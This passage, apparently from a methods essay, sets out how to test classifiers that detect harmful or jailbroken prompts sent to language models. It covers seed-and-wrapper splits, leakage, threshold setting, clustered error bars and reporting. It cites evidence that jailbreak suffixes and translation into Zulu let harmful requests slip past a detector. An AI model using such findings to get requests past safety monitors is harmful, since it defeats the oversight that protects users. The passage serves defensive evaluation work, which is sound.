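| 256 known | 3 new | 768 | Recall when someone puts a familiar request in a new disguise |
| 64 new | 8 known | 512 | Recall when someone puts a new request in a familiar jailbreak |
| 64 new | 3 new | 192 | Recall when both are new |

Requests without wrappers have to stay on the same side of the split as their seeds. Young and Moody's first prompt bank includes all 320 of MalwareBench's plain requests, so a developer who added that bank to the training data would undo the split.

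The table has no test of known seeds in known wrappers, because all of those prompts are in training. Holding out a random tenth of them, about 205, would provide one. Recall on the held-out prompts would be roughly the same as recall under a random split. The difference between this recall and recall on new seeds in known wrappers gives an estimate of how much shared seeds inflate the score.

Biologists have a similar problem when they predict whether two things interact, because every sample is a pair. *Uncover miRNA-Disease Association by Exploiting Global Network Similarity* credits Park and Marcotte with sorting test pairs into four classes, depending on whether both members, only the first, only the second, or neither appeared in training. Performance can differ greatly between classes. In *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction*, Atabaigi Elmi, Joeres and Kalinina (2026)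 retrained four models that predict which small molecules an enzyme acts on. One of them, FusionESP, had an AUC of 0.955 on the usual split, which already excludes close relatives of the training enzymes from the test. Holding out whole clusters of similar enzymes lowered its AUC to 0.912. Holding out clusters of similar molecules lowered it to 0.550, and holding out both lowered it to 0.543, little better than guessing, so a test grouped only by enzyme would have missed most of the drop.

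That dataset has 12,010 enzymes but only 1,354 molecules, so the same molecules recur in many pairs. The imbalance is even greater with 320 seeds and 11 wrappers, so a split by seed alone could leave a lot of leakage through the wrappers.

*Beyond AUROC* provides direct evidence that wrappers need their own test. One of its detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of a set of reference prompts. With the language model Llama-2, MTK caught 93.5 percent of 850 harmful requests, but 11.2 percent after the researchers added published jailbreak suffixes to them. The requests were otherwise identical, so the suffixes must have caused the drop.

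*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a crossed design to test a jailbreak defence. The researchers put 808 harmful requests through 12 attacks, producing 9,696 prompts. They trained on half of the requests in five of the attacks, and tested on the other half in all 12. They could therefore compare familiar and new attacks on the same unfamiliar requests. But the test set has no familiar requests in new attacks. The researchers also split each source of requests at random. AdvBench, which supplied 520 of the requests, contains many near-duplicates, so some test requests probably closely resembled training requests.

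A random draw of seeds and wrappers is enough for a full grid of unrelated items. When the items form clusters of different sizes, software can help. *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* presents a Python package that looks for splits with little similarity between training and test data. The paper proves that finding the best split is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, so the package looks for a good split instead.

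### Harmless prompts and the threshold

Each harmful seed needs a harmless partner with a similar topic and form. JailbreakBench, for example, pairs its 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones. The developer might pair a request for a program that secretly records an ex-partner's typing with a request for one that records key presses in the user's own game, to test the controls. The developer puts both requests in all 11 wrappers and keeps the pair on the same side of the split. This adds 3,520 harmless prompts, so half the prompts in each wrapper are now harmful and half are harmless.

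Without this balance, the classifier could learn to flag the wrapper. Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri found this kind of shortcut in data on drugs and the proteins they act on (*Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, 2026). Some drugs appeared almost exclusively in positive pairs. A crude baseline that used only how often each drug or protein appeared in positive pairs did about as well as advanced models. When they balanced the test data so that each drug or protein appeared about equally often in positive and negative pairs, the baseline's performance fell close to chance.

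Ahmadian and colleagues also argue that excluding every familiar item from a test is often too restrictive. That is a good reason to report all three test cells, not only the 192 prompts that are new in both respects.

The matched harmless prompts show whether the classifier can tell harmful requests from similar harmless ones, but they are a poor basis for setting the threshold because they are much harder than ordinary traffic. Prompts that are too easy are also a poor basis. *Beyond AUROC* set MTK's threshold to flag 5 percent of the harmless instructions in Dolly. MTK then flagged 11.6 to 27.2 percent of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model. Setting the threshold on other real-user prompts lowered the rate to between 3.2 and 5.4 percent.

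The developer should therefore set the threshold on recent harmless traffic from accounts that appear in neither the training nor the test data. This requires many independent groups, because a false positive rate of 1 percent on 704 harmless prompts allows only seven flags, and a single harmless seed in 11 wrappers could produce all seven.

Other choices, such as which model to keep, also need harmful examples. The developer could reserve 32 of the training seeds and one of the training wrappers for these choices, leaving 224 seeds in 7 wrappers, or 1,568 training prompts. The 64 test seeds and 3 test wrappers remain unused until the end.

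Recall at thresholds close to the chosen one is also worth reporting. With Llama-2, MTK's recall on one set of suffix attacks rose from 11.4 to 100 percent as the false positive rate rose from 5.4 to 7.6 percent.

### How much do 704 prompts count for?

The two cells with new seeds contain 704 prompts, 11 for each of the 64 seeds. Suppose the classifier catches 90 percent of them. The usual 95 percent margin of error is

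1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 704) = 2.2 points

This formula treats the 704 results as independent. But if a classifier misses a request in one wrapper, it is probably more likely to miss the same request in another. The design effect is the factor by which this similarity increases the variance of the average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per seed, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two prompts with the same seed. If ρ is 0, the results are unrelated, and if it is 1, the classifier catches either every version of a seed or none.

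With m = 11 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 6. The margin of error grows by a factor of √6, from 2.2 to 5.4 points, and the 704 prompts provide only as much information as 117 independent ones.

Extra wrappers therefore add little precision to the estimate. At the same ρ, 64 seeds would be equivalent to only 128 independent prompts even with an unlimited number of wrappers. Testing 128 seeds in five wrappers each would take fewer prompts (640) but would reduce the margin to 4.0 points.

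The value of 0.5 is an assumption, but a developer can calculate the uncertainty from the actual results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for pairs of results in the same group:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different prompts i and j in the same group. sᵢ is 1 if the classifier catches prompt i and 0 if it misses it, s̄ is the overall recall, and n is the number of prompts. A pair adds to the variance if the classifier catches both prompts or misses both, and reduces it if the classifier catches only one. If all groups have m prompts, the sum has n(m − 1) pairs, each contributing ρ·s̄(1 − s̄) on average. The formula then reduces to the ordinary variance multiplied by the design effect.

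Miller found that clustered standard errors were 1.1 to 3.05 times as large as ordinary ones on three language-model benchmarks. The benchmark closest to the present example is MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. Its ratio of 1.88 implies a ρ of about 0.28. If the misuse classifier had the same ρ, the margin would be 4.3 points.

Clustered errors can still be too small when there are few groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated small tests with grouped questions and found that clustered intervals contained the true value less often than they should have. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups was reliable at every test size. It gives each group its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean θ and concentration d. In this model ρ = 1/(d + 1), so a ρ of 0.5 corresponds to d = 1.

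Another option is to resample whole seeds, as Choi did with groups of similar programs. Chandrahas (2026) provides free software for this in *evalci* and warns that two common alternatives, Wilson and exact intervals, assume independent results. Resampling should work reasonably well with 64 seeds, but Bowyer and colleagues found that it also understates uncertainty in small tests.

When two classifiers are tested on the same prompts, Miller recommends taking the difference between their results on each prompt and calculating the clustered error of those differences. This is usually more precise than comparing two separate intervals, because classifiers tend to make errors on the same prompts. The developer can also compare results on new and known wrappers seed by seed, since the 64 test seeds appear in both.

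All these calculations group prompts by seed, so they describe how recall might change with other seeds in the same 11 wrappers, but not with other wrappers. *Beyond AUROC* acknowledges the same limitation in its own intervals, which don't cover new kinds of jailbreak. With only three new wrappers, listing the recall for each one is better than calculating an interval.

Rotating the held-out items would make better use of the data. The developer could divide the seeds into five folds and the wrappers into four, then train once for each of the 20 combinations, holding out one fold of each. Every prompt would be tested once by a classifier that had seen neither its seed nor its wrapper in training. Twenty training runs take little compute for a probe but may take too much for a guardrail model.

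### Averages, weak groups and zero misses

In a full grid, averaging over prompts gives the same recall as averaging over seeds. The two differ when some seeds have more versions than others, because one heavily repeated request can dominate the average over prompts, as Winwebsec dominates the malware samples in Malicia. The average over seeds better estimates recall on a new request. The average over prompts estimates recall on real traffic only if requests repeat as often in the test as in real use.

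The share of seeds with at least one version that gets past the classifier is also useful, since an attacker can try several wrappers. If recall is 90 percent and results are independent, 69 percent of seeds will have at least one miss among their 11 versions. If ρ is 1, only 10 percent will. At a ρ of 0.5, the model that Bowyer and colleagues used gives about 27 percent. Correlated results make recall harder to measure, but changing the wrapper also helps the attacker less often.

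Averages can also hide groups in which the classifier hardly works. With Llama-2 and a false positive rate of about 5 percent, MTK caught an average of 57.0 percent of attacks across twelve jailbreak methods. It caught only 3.4 percent of the requests translated into Zulu, although its AUC on them was 0.90. Changing a classifier to catch one type of attack can also make it worse at catching others. The researchers replaced 200 of MTK's 1,600 reference prompts with prompts that resembled one type of suffix attack. With Llama-3, recall on that attack rose from 0.2 to 100 percent, but average recall on the other eleven methods fell from 78.5 to 72.7 percent.

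The lowest recall among several groups can be misleading, because some groups will score badly by chance. If true recall were 90 percent in all 11 wrappers, with 64 independent results in each, the lowest observed recall would average about 84 percent. To avoid this bias, the developer can find the weakest wrapper using half of the test seeds and measure its recall on the other half. The test also needs a minimum group size. *Beyond AUROC* considers only jailbreak methods with at least 50 prompts when it counts detectors with a serious gap. Biswas omits the average confidence of a detector's misses when there are fewer than ten misses.

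If the classifier catches all 704 prompts, the formulas for the ordinary and clustered errors both give a margin of zero, which is wrong. The developer can instead count a seed as missed if any version of it gets through, and apply the upper bound on the miss rate that Jawad and colleagues use for zero misses, with seeds in place of prompts. At 95 percent confidence, this bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/G) for G independent seeds. For 64 seeds, it is 4.6 percent, compared with 0.4 percent if the developer wrongly treated the 704 prompts as independent. The developer would need 299 seeds without a miss to bring the bound below 1 percent.

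By the same calculation, testing only three new wrappers proves little. Even if none of them got a request past the classifier, the upper limit for the share of new wrappers that could do so would be 63 percent. That limit assumes the three are a random sample of the wrappers attackers will use, but attackers will choose the ones that work.

### What should a report disclose?

Miller recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions, and *Beyond AUROC* recommends reporting the false positive rate on realistic traffic and recall for each type of attack. A report on a grouped test should include:

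- **Groups:** how the developer identified related seeds and wrappers, how many groups there are, and how large the biggest is.
- **Overlap:** how the developer searched for relatives of the test prompts in all labelled training data, and when the test requests became public.
- **Results by cell:** recall for new seeds, new wrappers and both together, with the number of prompts, seeds and wrappers in each cell, and the random-split score for comparison.
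- **Harmless data:** where the harmless prompts came from, and whether they use the same wrappers as the harmful ones.
- **Threshold:** which data the developer used to set it, the intended false positive rate, and the actual rates on real traffic and on matched harmless prompts.
- **Other choices:** which data the developer used to select models, features or written instructions.
- **Weak groups:** recall for each wrapper and category of harm, including the worst, and the share of seeds with at least one miss.
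- **Uncertainty:** the method used for the intervals, whether it treats prompts or seeds as independent, and how many groups had no misses.
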